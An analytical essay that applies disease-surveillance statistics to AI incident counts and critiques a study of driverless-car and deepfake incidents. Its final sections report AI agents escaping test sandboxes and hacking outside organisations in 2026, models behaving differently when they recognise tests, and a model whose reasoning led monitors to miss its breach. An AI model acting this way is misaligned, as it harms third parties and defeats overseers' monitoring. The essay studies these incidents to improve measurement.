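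Diagnoses then fell steeply as Korean doctors and the media criticised unnecessary screening. Such criticism would be unlikely to shrink a real epidemic so quickly. *Decreasing trends in thyroid cancer incidence in South Korea* reports that the rate of anaplastic thyroid cancer, the deadliest form, did not change while the total rose and fell.

Deaths work as a check only if analysts divide them by the right number. In *Thyroid cancer-specific mortality during 2005–2018 in Korea, aftermath of the overdiagnosis issue*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024) calculated death rates among diagnosed patients. The rate fell from 1.94 deaths per 1,000 patient-years for people diagnosed in 2005 to 0.76 for those diagnosed in 2013, then rose to 2.70 for those diagnosed in 2018. The researchers worry that doctors may now be overlooking dangerous cancers.

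That is possible, but less screening would produce the same pattern. When doctors find fewer harmless tumours, the patients they diagnose are sicker on average. The study also followed patients diagnosed in 2018 for two years at most, and the most aggressive cancers kill early. Deaths within a year of diagnosis, a fairer comparison, were about as common among patients diagnosed in 2015–2018 as in 2005–2011. Similarly, the average recorded loss from AI incidents falls when a company starts to log more small incidents.

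### Microcephaly in Brazil

In late 2015, doctors in north-east Brazil noticed an unusual number of babies with microcephaly, an abnormally small head that often reflects a damaged brain. Zika virus had recently reached the country. Victora, Schuler-Faccini and colleagues (2016) report in *Microcephaly in Brazil* that the country had recorded fewer than 200 cases a year until then. From mid-2015 to the end of January 2016, it recorded 4,783 suspected cases. Doctors had fully examined 1,103 of them and confirmed only 404, or 37%. The share among all suspected cases was probably lower, because babies with obvious deformities tended to be examined first.

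Part of the problem was the definition of a suspected case, which changed during the surge. Victora and colleagues estimated how many babies each definition would flag in a year if health workers measured every newborn in Brazil, and what share of true cases it would catch.

| Rule for a suspected case | Babies flagged a year | True cases caught |
|---|---|---|
| Head of 33 cm or less at full term (until December 2015) | 602,000 | 92% |
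| Head of 32 cm or less at full term (from December 2015) | 178,000 | 86% |
| More than 2 standard deviations below average for age and sex | 63,000 | 85% |
| More than 3 standard deviations below average for age and sex | 3,000 | 57% |

With rules this broad, the count depended mostly on how many babies people measured. The old baseline of 200 cases a year nationwide was also too low. *Risk of microcephaly after Zika virus infection in Brazil, 2015 to 2016* (Jaenisch, Rosenberger and colleagues, 2017) cites a background rate of 1.98 per 10,000 births, which would mean about 570 cases a year. *Microcephaly in north-east Brazil* estimated that about 4,650 babies born in the state of Paraíba in 2014, before the surge, would have met the health ministry's criterion, compared with the roughly 37 implied by the official rate.

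But there was a real epidemic. Brady, Osgood-Zimmerman and colleagues (2019) matched records of Zika and microcephaly across Brazil in *The association between Zika virus infection and microcephaly in Brazil 2015–2017*. They counted only babies whose scans showed brain defects, and found 2,791 between January 2015 and May 2017. Without Zika, they would have expected about 645 (95% interval 149 to 1,854). The excess was about 2,100 babies, and more than 900 even at the top of that interval.

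Brady and colleagues also checked whether better reporting could explain the rise. Reported rates of other birth defects had not gone up, though they probably would have if hospitals had become more thorough in general. This check can't rule out extra attention to small heads in particular, which were in the news. The brain scans and the timing are stronger evidence. According to NEJM Journal Watch, microcephaly rose about 23 weeks after Zika cases did, which fits the finding that infection in the first six months of pregnancy carried the greatest risk.

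Both sides of the early argument were therefore partly right. Most suspected cases were healthy babies, but confirmed cases were about four times the expected number. A surge in AI incidents could likewise result mostly from a change in reporting and still include a serious new danger.

### Comparing shares of drug reports

Drug regulators collect reports of suspected side effects from doctors, patients and companies. They face the same gap as AI incident databases, because they often don't know how many people took a drug or what share of reactions anyone reported. Disproportionality analysis avoids both unknowns by asking whether one reaction makes up an unusually large share of a drug's reports. Suppose a new drug has 200 reports:

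| | Liver injury | Other reactions | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drug | a = 20 | b = 180 | 200 |
| All other drugs | c = 1,000 | d = 49,000 | 50,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) is

PRR = [a/(a + b)] / [c/(c + d)] = (20/200)/(1,000/50,000) = 10%/2% = 5

*The role of antipsychotics and other drugs on the development and progression*, a study of a rare drug reaction, notes that the European Medicines Agency uses this measure. The usual criteria for a signal are a PRR of at least 2, at least three cases, and a chi-squared value of at least 4, which makes chance an unlikely explanation. Here the chi-squared value is about 60. Regulators check thousands of drug–reaction pairs, so some analysts also correct for multiple testing, as *A Real-World Pharmacovigilance Analysis of the Safety Profiles Associated with Anti-MRSA Agents* does for a group of antibiotics.

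If twice as many people take the new drug, a and b both double and the PRR stays at 5. The same happens if doctors become twice as likely to report every kind of reaction to it. But the PRR is not a measure of risk, and it can change for reasons unrelated to the drug's effect on the liver:

- If publicity doubles the reports of liver injury from the new drug, the PRR rises from 5 to about 9.
- If the manufacturer fixes a problem that caused 100 of the 180 other reports, the PRR doubles to 10, although there are no more liver injuries than before.
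- If a different drug brings in 4,000 new reports of liver injury, the PRR falls to about 1.1 and the signal disappears.

An analyst could compare AI products in the same way. If 30% of reports about one AI agent involve deleted files, compared with 10% for other agents, the PRR is 3, and engineers should look at how that agent handles files. This works only when reports name the product, and many records in the AI Incident Database do not. The ratio would also miss a fault that made every product worse at once, because it compares products only with each other.

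### Checking the data every week

Regulators who monitor a new vaccine want to look at the data every week, but each look adds another chance of a false alarm. Ten evenly spaced looks, each with a standard 5% test, raise the overall chance of a false alarm to about 19%. The maximised sequential probability ratio test, or MaxSPRT, which Martin Kulldorff and colleagues developed for drug and vaccine monitoring, keeps that overall chance at 5% however often the analyst looks.

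At each look, the analyst compares the number of adverse events so far, c, with the number expected at the background rate, μ. If c is larger than μ, the test statistic is

LLR = c ln(c/μ) − (c − μ)

The LLR is the logarithm of how many times more probable the data are at the best-fitting higher rate than at the background rate. The analyst doesn't have to guess the size of the increase, as a CUSUM chart requires. The test raises an alarm if the LLR reaches a critical value, which depends on how long the monitoring will last. If monitoring will end when the expected number of events at the background rate reaches ten, the critical value is about 3.5.

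Suppose the background rate is one event every two weeks in a vaccinated group that stays the same size:

| Weeks | Expected events | Observed events | LLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 5 | 1.6 |
| 6 | 3 | 8 | 2.8 |
| 8 | 4 | 11 | 4.1 |

The alarm comes at eight weeks. An ordinary one-off test would have been significant at six weeks, with a p-value of 1.2%, so guarding against false alarms from repeated looks at the data delays the alarm by about two weeks in this case.

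MaxSPRT depends on knowing the background rate. If the true expected number at eight weeks was six instead of four, the LLR would be only 1.7 and there should have been no alarm. AI developers can avoid this problem when they release a new model by sending half of their users to the old one for a while. If the two models are equally safe, each incident is equally likely to come from either, and the chance that 15 or more of 20 incidents come from the new model is about 2%. A version of MaxSPRT for such comparisons allows the developer to check after every incident.

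### Sentinel sites and hard outcomes

In sentinel surveillance, a few chosen sites report every case they see, so the effort to find cases stays roughly constant. In April 2015, the Brazilian city of Salvador asked ten emergency health centres to look for patients with an unexplained rash, later linked to Zika. *Time Lags between Exanthematous Illness Attributed to Zika Virus, Guillain-Barré Syndrome* describes how the centres searched their records back to February and then reported weekly. In late May, as cases fell, the city kept only the three centres that had reported the most. A fair comparison of the weeks before and after that change would use data from only those three centres.

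AI has no such network, but one would not have to be large. Suppose 20 companies agreed to log every incident their AI agents caused, along with the number of tasks the agents carried out. If the agents handled five million tasks a month and caused four incidents per million, the companies would log about 20 incidents a month. A doubling to 40 with no change in the number of tasks would stand out within a month, and neither news coverage nor wider use could explain it. However, the network would almost never record a disaster that happens once in a billion tasks, and companies that volunteer are probably more careful than the rest.

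For rare disasters, a better check is to count hard outcomes, which are harms, such as deaths, that people record whether or not anyone suspects AI. Death counts helped expose the false epidemic in South Korea because more screening could not create more deaths. For AI, hard outcomes might include deaths, insurance payouts and hours of lost service at hospitals or banks. If reports of AI-enabled fraud tripled while banks' total fraud losses stayed flat, a likely explanation would be that people had become better at recognizing AI's role, though criminals might also have switched to AI without stealing more.

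An incident's outcome may be certain even when AI's role in it is not. For example, a coroner can establish that a person died by suicide, but cannot easily establish whether a chatbot contributed.

### Where the analogy breaks down

The Farrington algorithm assumes that counts from the past five years can predict this week's count. For AI incidents in December 2026, those five years would start before the release of ChatGPT. Even a baseline of a few months can be out of date, because a new model can change the rate within weeks, as OpenAI's updates apparently did for chatbot conversations about suicide in 2025. Growth in use would also tend to cause alarms week after week, because the algorithm drops the trend if its forecast exceeds every past count.

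AI failures can also spread much faster than infections. An infection usually passes from person to person over days or weeks, so weekly counts can give useful warning. A company can send a faulty model to all its users in an afternoon, so a weekly count would come after most of the damage was done.

A fall in detected AI misuse is weaker evidence of safety than a fall in measles cases. Viruses evolve without knowing how they are tracked, but criminals who misuse AI can read surveillance reports and may change their methods to avoid detection. Suppose a developer catches 80 of 100 attempted attacks in one quarter. The attackers then learn what gave them away, and the developer catches only 60 of 200 in the next quarter. The recorded count has fallen by 25% even though the number of attacks has doubled.

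The largest difference may be that no organization confirms AI incidents the way a laboratory confirms infections. Biopsies confirmed the diagnoses in Los Angeles, and brain scans distinguished sick babies from healthy ones in Brazil. The editors of the AI Incident Database can check whether a source supports a claim, but they usually can't examine the system involved. The Loss of Control Observatory relies on screenshots, and most of its early cases barely met its standard of evidence. Developers have logs that could confirm many cases, but they have reasons to keep them private. Running the model again may not confirm an incident, because the model can respond differently each time.

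Investigators could still confirm a sample. Suppose developers opened their logs for 50 incidents chosen at random from a database's 300, and investigators used the logs to confirm 20. The share of real cases would be about 40%, with a 95% interval from 28% to 54%. Repeating this every year would show whether a rising count reflected more real incidents or more false ones. The sample has to be random, because investigators who start with the most striking cases, as Brazil's doctors did, will overestimate how many of the rest are real.

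## A trial of disease-surveillance methods on AI incidents

In their April 2026 study, Abraham and colleagues tried health agencies' surveillance methods on two kinds of AI incident, driverless-car failures and harm from deepfakes. They took both series from the AI Incident Database. They could check the driverless-car results against another source, because California requires companies that test these cars to report every collision within ten days. No comparable source exists for deepfakes.

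### Six phases and three corrections

During an epidemic, health agencies often declare a phase, such as acceleration or decline, because their counts are too unreliable for precise estimates. Abraham and colleagues define six phases for a type of AI incident. They assign each month a phase based on how many standard deviations its count lies above or below the long-run average and whether counts have been rising over three months. They give the thresholds below for cars.

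| Phase | Intended meaning | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| No Evidenced Occurrence | Nobody has recorded an incident | Count of zero |
| Rare Occurrence | Scattered incidents, an early warning | Below −0.3 and rising |
| Rapid Expansion | Incidents grow faster than use | Rising, at any level |
| Endemic and Unmitigated | Incidents settle at a high level | At least 0.3, not rising |
| Endemic and Mitigated | Incidents continue at a lower level | From −0.3 to 0.3, not rising |
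| Rare and Mitigated | Safeguards keep incidents rare | Below −0.3, not rising |

The rules contain no information about safeguards, so "mitigated" means only that the count is fairly low and not rising.

Before looking for changes, Abraham and colleagues make up to three corrections:

1. **Reporting delay.** They use nowcasting to scale up the most recent months, six for cars and four for deepfakes. The latest deepfake month can grow up to fivefold.
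2. **Exposure.** They adjust for miles driven in California or, for deepfakes, for the popularity of the software. The mileage data cover only four years, so the car phases rest on counts rather than rates.
3. **Media attention.** They adjust the deepfake series for Google searches. They left the car series alone, judging that bursts of coverage were too short to bias it.

They then look for changes of regime with PELT, which cuts a series into segments. For driverless cars, they also use a hidden Markov model, which assumes recurring states, and give it six states to match the six phases. The car data were too sparse for this model, and each state ended up describing little more than a single monthly count. The model therefore gives no evidence that driverless cars have gone through more than one regime.

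### Driverless cars

The database held 75 driverless-car incidents from July 2014 to February 2025, and 57% of months had none. The average was about 0.6 a month, so a single incident puts a month above average, and the two "rare" phases could never occur. A month with one incident is about 0.44 standard deviations above the average. Under the stated threshold of 0.3, such a month is "unmitigated" if counts are not rising, and 30% of all months fall into that phase. The published share is 10%, which matches a threshold of 0.5. Raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.5 moves 26 months from "unmitigated" to "mitigated" without any change in the cars or their safeguards.

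The comparison with California's collision reports starts in January 2019. The correlation between the two monthly counts is 0.123, so one accounts for only about 1.5% of the variation in the other. Slow news coverage does not explain the weak correlation, because shifting one series by up to six months in either direction raises it to 0.199 at most, which is still not statistically significant.

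The two series fall into the same phase in 15.3% of months, when chance alone would produce 9.7%. Cohen's kappa, a measure that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, is

κ = (0.153 − 0.097)/(1 − 0.097) = 0.062

Much of this disagreement was unavoidable. The database had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months that Abraham and colleagues say they compared, and the collision reports never fell into the zero-incident phase. In the other 39 months, the phases matched 13 times, against about eight expected by chance. That is still poor, but it is less damning than a kappa of 0.062 suggests. (January 2019 to February 2025 is 74 months, not 85, which leaves some doubt about the exact figures.)

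PELT found three changepoints in the database's series and five in the collision reports. Two dates, February 2021 and November 2024, appear in both sets. All the dates fall a multiple of five months after January 2019, which suggests that the software tested only every fifth month, as one popular PELT package does by default. With 14 candidate dates, the probability of two or more matches by chance is about 27%, compared with about 1% if every month had been a candidate.

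The clearest failure followed Cruise's suspension of its robotaxi service in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Cruise's reported collisions fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. In the AI Incident Database, the average number of driverless-car incidents rose slightly over the next six months, which Abraham and colleagues attribute to heavy news coverage. The rise was not significant, but the database's news-based count did not reflect the large fall in collisions. If their explanation is right, they should also have corrected the driverless-car series for media attention.

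Dividing incidents by miles driven also did little to show whether risk had changed. From December 2020 to November 2024, the database recorded 39 incidents while companies reported 23.4 million autonomous miles, or 1.67 incidents per million. The rate fell by 0.023 per million miles each month, which Abraham and colleagues read as a sign that growing use, rather than growing risk, explains the incident counts. However, the trend was not significant (p = 0.274). Its 95% interval runs from about −0.065 to +0.019, and at the upper end the rate would have risen by more than half its average over the four years. The rate also divides incidents from several states by miles from California alone.

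### A break in the deepfake series

For deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues used 296 incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. Nobody knows how many deepfakes people make, so as a substitute for exposure they used the combined stars of eight deepfake tools on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Users star a project to bookmark it. They halved each star's weight every 24 months, since old tools fall out of use. For media attention, they used the popularity of the search term "deepfake" on Google Trends, which rates terms from 0 to 100.

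A regression then predicts the number of incidents in each month t:

ln μₜ = α + β₁t + β₂t² + β₃ × searches + ln(exposure)

The "excess risk" is ln(yₜ/μₜ), where yₜ is the recorded count after the correction for delay. Abraham and colleagues expressed it in standard deviations and ran PELT on it, with this result:

| Period | Months | Incidents a month | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2017–June 2020 | 40 | 0.2 | −0.05 |
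| July 2020–February 2022 | 20 | 0.3 | −0.83 |
| March 2022–September 2025 | 43 | 6.5 | +0.43 |

They conclude that deepfake risk moved irreversibly from a dormant phase to an endemic one in March 2022, about a year before the raw count surged, and then stayed 0.43 standard deviations above baseline for 43 months.

That baseline is the average of the whole series, so the three periods have to balance out at about zero. The last period is high partly because the middle one is low, and that low value is itself suspect. Incidents became slightly more common in those 20 months, but the regression predicted a larger increase. Most of those months had no incidents, and the logarithm of zero is undefined, so the result depends on what small number replaces each zero. If the regression predicts 0.5 incidents for a month, replacing zero with 0.1 gives an excess risk of −1.6 before standardising, while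 replacing it with 0.5 gives zero.

If deepfakes had become steadily more dangerous, the time terms, t and t², would have absorbed most of the increase, and the excess risk would have stayed roughly flat. The method can therefore detect a departure from smooth growth but can't measure how much the risk has grown.

### Can stars and searches carry the finding?

Abraham and colleagues link the break to the release of two easy face-swapping tools, Roop and FaceFusion, but the release dates contradict this. The table gives the creation dates of the GitHub projects for six of the eight tools, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, and RepositoryStats' *deepfakes / faceswap*.

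| Tool | Project created | Compared with March 2022 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| faceswap | 19 December 2017 | 51 months earlier | RepositoryStats |
| DeepFaceLab | 4 June 2018 | 45 months earlier | Ecosyste.ms |
| RVC (voice cloning) | 27 March 2023 | 12 months later | Ecosyste.ms |
| Roop | 28 May 2023 | 14 months later | Ecosyste.ms |
| FaceFusion | 17 August 2023 | 17 months later | Ecosyste.ms |
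| Deep-Live-Cam | 24 September 2023 | 18 months later | Ecosyste.ms |

Neither tool could have caused a break in March 2022. The study's own appendix describes Roop as the trigger for the 2023 surge. Something else could have caused a real break in 2022, but the study offers no other mechanism.

The dates also show a weakness in the exposure index. Abraham and colleagues picked the top eight tools as of December 2025, so at least half of them did not exist until a year after the supposed break. The index also omits tools that were popular in 2021 but have since faded. GitHub stars don't count people who make deepfakes on a website or phone app and never visit GitHub.

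Star counts can also change for reasons unrelated to use. DeepFaceLab had 46,283 stars in July 2024 according to Ecosyste.ms, but about 19,300 in November 2026 according to Star History's *iperov/DeepFaceLab*. Users rarely remove this many stars, so the fall probably reflects a change to the project's page. An analyst who used the later figure would give one of the main early tools less than half the weight it would get from the earlier one.

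Finally, Abraham and colleagues rescaled the index to run from 10 to 100. Exposure in their regression can therefore grow at most tenfold, however much the number of stars or the use of deepfakes grew.

The adjustment for attention is just as uncertain. When searches were one standard deviation higher, the regression predicted 88% more incidents, but the 95% interval runs from 15% fewer to about four times as many. What the searches measure is also unclear. Moon and Barlev (2026), in *Google search data for psychological scientists*, note that Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu cases from searches, lost accuracy partly because healthy people looked up symptoms they had heard about in the news. Someone who searches for "deepfake" may likewise have read about a scandal, or may want to make a deepfake, in which case the search is a sign of exposure rather than attention.

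Moon and Barlev also note that Google marks a change in its data at the start of 2022, two months before the supposed break. Myburgh (2022), in *Infodemiologists Beware*, studied what seems to be the same change in a related Google tool by comparing search data downloaded before and after it. The two downloads had a typical correlation of about 0.96 for 2019 to 2021 but 0.26 for early 2022, when the new values were mostly higher. If the public index also rose artificially, the regression would have predicted too many incidents from January 2022 onwards. That would tend to hide a rise in risk, so it does not explain the break, but it makes any date close to January 2022 less reliable.

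### Robust to what?

Abraham and colleagues repeated the deepfake analysis with different settings and report that the move from dormant to endemic appeared every time, but the date of the break varied. With half-lives of 6 and 12 months for the stars, the break came in February 2022. With a half-life of 24 months, it came in September 2021, six months earlier than in the main analysis, even though that analysis also used 24 months.

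The number of segments depends on the penalty that PELT applies to each changepoint. Abraham and colleagues tested 20 evenly spaced penalties from 0.5 to 10 and preferred three segments because that result appeared ten times, for penalties from 3 to 7.5. Five segments appeared four times, for penalties from 1 to 2.5. Both ranges span a factor of 2.5, so the two results are equally stable on a ratio scale, and the three-segment result looks more stable only because the penalties were evenly spaced.

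In the five-segment version, March 2022 is no longer a changepoint. The main rise comes in January 2023, when the raw count also surged, and from February 2025 the excess risk is back near its average, at +0.05. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the drop could be a real improvement or just growth in the star index. Either way, it is hard to reconcile with an irreversible shift. Their rules label this last period "Rare and Mitigated", although it had 13.2 incidents a month, more than any other period.

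They also had to choose how much clustering to allow for. They chose a value that made the data about 200,000 times less probable than the best-fitting value did, because it left more structure in the excess risk for PELT to detect. The break also appeared with the best-fitting value, so this choice did not create it, but choosing a setting because it helps to find changes is poor practice in a study looking for one.

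Every repeat used the same incidents, the same eight tools and the same search term, so an error in any of these could have skewed all the results in a similar way. Better checks would replace the inputs, for example by using downloads instead of stars, or fraud reports from banks instead of news stories. Abraham and colleagues could also run the procedure on simulated incidents that grow smoothly, to see how often it finds a break that isn't there.

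The same caution applies to their claims about policy. They compared the three months before a TikTok policy of August 2020 with the three months after, and credit the policy with lowering deepfake risk by 1.78 standard deviations (p = 0.002). At 0.2 or 0.3 incidents a month, those six months would have contained only one or two incidents.

The database recorded an average of 0.7 deepfake incidents a month from October 2021 to December 2022 and 6.7 a month over the next 25 months, a difference far too large to be chance. But the study can't establish whether the risk per use changed, or whether anything in particular happened in March 2022.

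### Who should declare a phase?

Abraham and colleagues propose that experts declare phases, as health authorities do, using the statistics as only one input. They recount that a blog post from the AI Incident Database called deepfake fraud a default business model, and that the Guardian reported this four days later as the finding of a study. People will evidently act on such declarations, so it matters who makes them and how.

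There is a good case for using experts, who can see from the incident reports that human drivers were supervising the Teslas in the database, or that collisions fell after Cruise's suspension. Epidemiologists do the same when they investigate an alarm. In the abstract of the conference version, Abraham and colleagues describe the framework's contribution as "structuring expert judgment, not replacing it", and report that expert reading found regime boundaries that the statistics had missed.

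The evidence for that claim is weak, because they read the reports themselves instead of convening a panel. They left out the Tesla incidents and chose three events: Waymo's first incident in California in February 2016, Cruise's arrival by June 2022, and its exit in October 2023. The first predates the period covered by the comparison with the collision reports. The other two fall six months and two months, respectively, from the nearest changepoint in those reports. But about three quarters of all months in the comparison lie within six months of a changepoint, so a date picked at random would often have matched as well.

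They also knew the outcome beforehand. Anyone who followed the industry knew about Cruise's suspension, and the same study includes the collision data that the reading was meant to recover. Experts who know the history can nearly always find an event close to a changepoint and treat it as the cause, as happened with Roop and FaceFusion. They can also change the labels. Under the six-phase rules, the deepfake period after March 2022 was "Endemic and Mitigated", but Abraham and colleagues changed this to "Unmitigated" because no policy had been shown to reduce the risk. The change may be sensible, and they disclose it, but another panel could have kept the original label.

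Abraham and colleagues also assumed, when interpreting the car data, that companies rarely make their cars more dangerous, so changes in incidents mostly reflect miles driven. This assumption rules out in advance the kind of regime shift a safety regulator would most want to detect. They accept that they identified changes in deployment rather than in underlying risk.

In a fairer test, several experts would work separately and declare a phase each quarter before that quarter's collision reports came out, so they couldn't gain an advantage by fitting phases to a known history. Each would also write down what evidence would change their mind. After a few years, researchers could measure how often the experts agreed and whether they predicted the collision rate better than simply assuming that nothing had changed.

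Experts also need a way to decline. Mengesha and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the Abraham study, replace the six phases with four categories, based on whether exposure and harm per exposure are rising or falling:

| | Harm per exposure rising | Harm per exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| **Exposure rising** | Escalating | Mitigating |
| **Exposure falling** | Concentrating | Receding |

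They add a fifth answer, "unclassifiable", for cases where the evidence can't show whether incidents per use rose or fell. Deepfakes probably belong there. Recorded incidents grew almost tenfold after 2022, but if use of deepfake tools could have grown anywhere from threefold to thirtyfold, incidents per use may have tripled or fallen by two thirds.

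## Red-team findings and the test breaches of summer 2026

Testers know how many times a harm could have occurred, a number that is missing for deepfakes. If a developer runs the same test 1,000 times on each new model, the exposure is 1,000 every time, and the same software records every result, including failures that a journalist would not find interesting.

### What a fixed test can measure

Suppose the invoice company keeps a set of 1,000 trick invoices, such as duplicates and forgeries, and has each new version of its agents process them in a sealed copy of its payment system. The old version wrongly pays 40 and the new version 80. If the two versions were equally reliable, a gap that large would occur about once in 6,000 tries. The test takes an afternoon, whereas with real invoices, at four incidents a year, the company would need more than two years to detect a doubling of the incident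 rate, even if it knew the old rate exactly.

The company can't work out the real incident rate from the test alone, because that rate also depends on how often real invoices are this tricky. If one in 10,000 is, a million invoices include 100 tricky ones, and the agents will wrongly pay 4 of them at the old failure rate and 8 at the new one. If one in 1,000 is, they will wrongly pay 40 at the old rate and 80 at the new one. Either way, the company learns that its risk has roughly doubled, provided that real tricky invoices resemble those in the test.

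That conclusion also holds only if the test stays the same. Testers often add harder scenarios once models pass the old ones, which raises the failure rate without any change in the models. They can correct for this by running an old model on the new scenarios, much as the CDC counted AIDS cases under both definitions.

Testers also get better at their work. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of failing on each attempt. A tester who tries each scenario once will record a failure in 2% of scenarios, but a tester who has learned to try ten different wordings will record a failure in about 18%.

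Red-teamers build scenarios to provoke bad behaviour, so models usually fail far more often in them than in ordinary use. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox, a sealed test environment, in 1.5% of runs in one set of tests where it had no other way to solve its task.

Finally, a model may recognise a test and behave differently. Suppose it misbehaves in 5% of the runs it recognises as tests and 20% of the rest. If it recognises one test in five, its measured rate is 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 5% = 17%. If the next version recognises four in five, the measured rate falls to 8%, although the model is no safer in real use. The bias can also go the other way, since a model may misbehave more when it treats a run as having no real consequences.

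### Why a ranking is not a trend

In early December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often AI agents cheat in 25 test scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

These are differences between models at one date. To find out whether agents cheat more than they used to, Gray Swan would have to run the same scenarios on successive versions of each model. Google's two entries don't establish a trend, even though the model with the higher version number cheated far less, because the two may differ in size, price and purpose as well as in age. Sorting all the models by release date would also mix the effect of time with differences between developers.

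The rate of cheating can also change while every model stays the same. If a company gives 90% of its tasks to GPT-6.2 Astra and 10% to Gemini 3.8 Flash, and those tasks resemble Gray Swan's scenarios, its agents will cheat in about 7% of tasks. If it reverses the shares to save money, they will cheat in 57%. The risk regime has then shifted for that company, although no model's score on the tracker has changed.

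Small gaps in the ranking may depend on very few scenarios. If each of the 25 scenarios has the same number of runs, each can add up to 4 percentage points to a model's score. A single scenario could therefore explain the gap between Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Neon, and more runs of the same scenarios would not show whether the gap holds in others. The gap between the top and bottom of the ranking is much more reliable, because a model can't reach 62.8% without cheating in at least 16 scenarios.

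### Forecasting rare behaviour from small tests

By the rule of three, 1,000 clean tests limit the failure rate only to about 0.3%, which is little comfort when users will send the model billions of queries. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more out of a test of that size by measuring how close each query came to causing a failure. Most of them work at Anthropic. Their method has four steps:

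1. Draw a random sample of queries and estimate each one's elicitation probability, p, which is the chance that the model's reply to it shows the harmful behaviour. Testers can send the same query many times, or calculate the probability that the model gives one particular harmful answer.
2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which spreads out the very small probabilities.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
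4. Extend the line to the much smaller shares that matter after release.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory and amounts to assuming that the scores have an exponential tail. If Q(n) is the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds, the line implies

−ln Q(n) = C n⁻ᵏ

where the ten highest scores determine C and k. Suppose a test of 1,000 queries gives the first two rows of this table. The logarithm of the probability shrinks by a third for each tenfold increase in n, and continuing the pattern gives the rest.

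| Riskiest query in | Chance of a harmful reply to it | |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 | Forecast |

No query in the test came close to producing a harmful reply, but the forecast probability of at least one harmful reply in a million queries is about 1 in 15.

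Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances. They forecast the risk of the worst query in simulated deployments of up to 90,000 queries. Forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. The average error across all the sizes they tried was larger, at 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about fiftyfold, because some forecasts were very far off. A simpler method that fitted a log-normal curve to all the queries was off by about 250-fold on average. It also made the more dangerous mistake of forecasting too low a risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method.

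In multiple-choice tests of whether a model would seek power or avoid being shut down, the method's forecasts of the model's highest probability of choosing the harmful answer were off by 5 percentage points on average. The average error was larger, at 14 points, when the model had never favoured the harmful answer during the test, which is when developers would need the forecasts most. The log-normal method's average error in those cases was 18 points.

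Several things could make these forecasts fail. They depend on only ten queries, so luck in the sample can change them a great deal. If the first row of the table had been 1 in 215,000 instead of 1 in a million, the forecast for 100,000 queries would have fallen from 1 in 60 to about 1 in 180. Jones and colleagues also drew the test queries and the deployment queries from the same source, but real users change what they ask as they learn what works, and they use models in ways no tester thought of. Nobody has checked the forecasts against billions of real queries, and an agent's run of many hours takes far more time and computing to repeat than a single reply.

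Within those limits, such forecasts can help explain a surge. If a harmful behaviour first appears after about as many queries as the forecast implied, growth in use is enough to explain it. If it appears after a hundredth as many, the model or its users have probably changed, unless the forecast was far off.

### The breaches and the searches

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had got out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Other organisations then began searching their own test records.

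Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search of 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. In six of those runs, a model gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's systems. Four of the six runs affected the same organisation, so Anthropic counted three incidents.

In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, Anthropic found a set that its earlier search had missed, including a fourth incident from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds. An automated first stage flagged 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

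The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found its case in late July, when its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. AISI's *Incident Report* records 122 runs of one evaluation with seven models. In ten of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations.

| Whose tests | When the events happened | Records examined | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 2026 | METR's review of the Hugging Face breach | About 700 agents attacked one company |
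| Anthropic | January–July 2026 | 141,006 runs, then about 481 million transcripts | Four incidents in seven runs |
| AISI | 25–28 July 2026 | 122 runs | Unsanctioned actions in ten runs |
| METR | – | Initial scan of its own tests | No evidence of agents hacking third parties |

The figure of 700 comes from the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), and METR (2026) reports the scan of its own tests. Meta and Google also confirmed breaches. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during a test, and the Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

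The events were more spread out than their disclosures, which would appear on a chart as a sudden outbreak beginning in late July. Developers found many of the events only because OpenAI's announcement led them to look, which is a form of stimulated reporting. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed anything themselves, so without the search those incidents would probably never have entered any database.

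The databases make the timing even less clear. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) appears under 1 September, though it concerns events from April to July. The AI Incident Database has one entry for the AISI case, which covers ten runs and 19 separate actions.

Anthropic's large search probably catches more than half of incidents like the four known ones, since a search that caught only half would find all four only about 6% of the time. Even if it caught only half, it would have about a 6% chance of missing all of another four. Dozens of undiscovered breaches are therefore unlikely, unless they look different from the known ones. That exception deserves some weight because Claude did the reviewing. New monitors that Anthropic tried out, which read a model's reasoning, would have missed the incident involving Claude Mythos 5 because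 the model's reasoning led them to classify its surroundings as simulated.

Anthropic has run cybersecurity tests since February 2025, and the earliest breach it found dates from January 2026. If the search covered the older tests, this suggests a real change. But Anthropic started with one set of 40 challenges and has added more since, so there were fewer chances for a breach in 2025.

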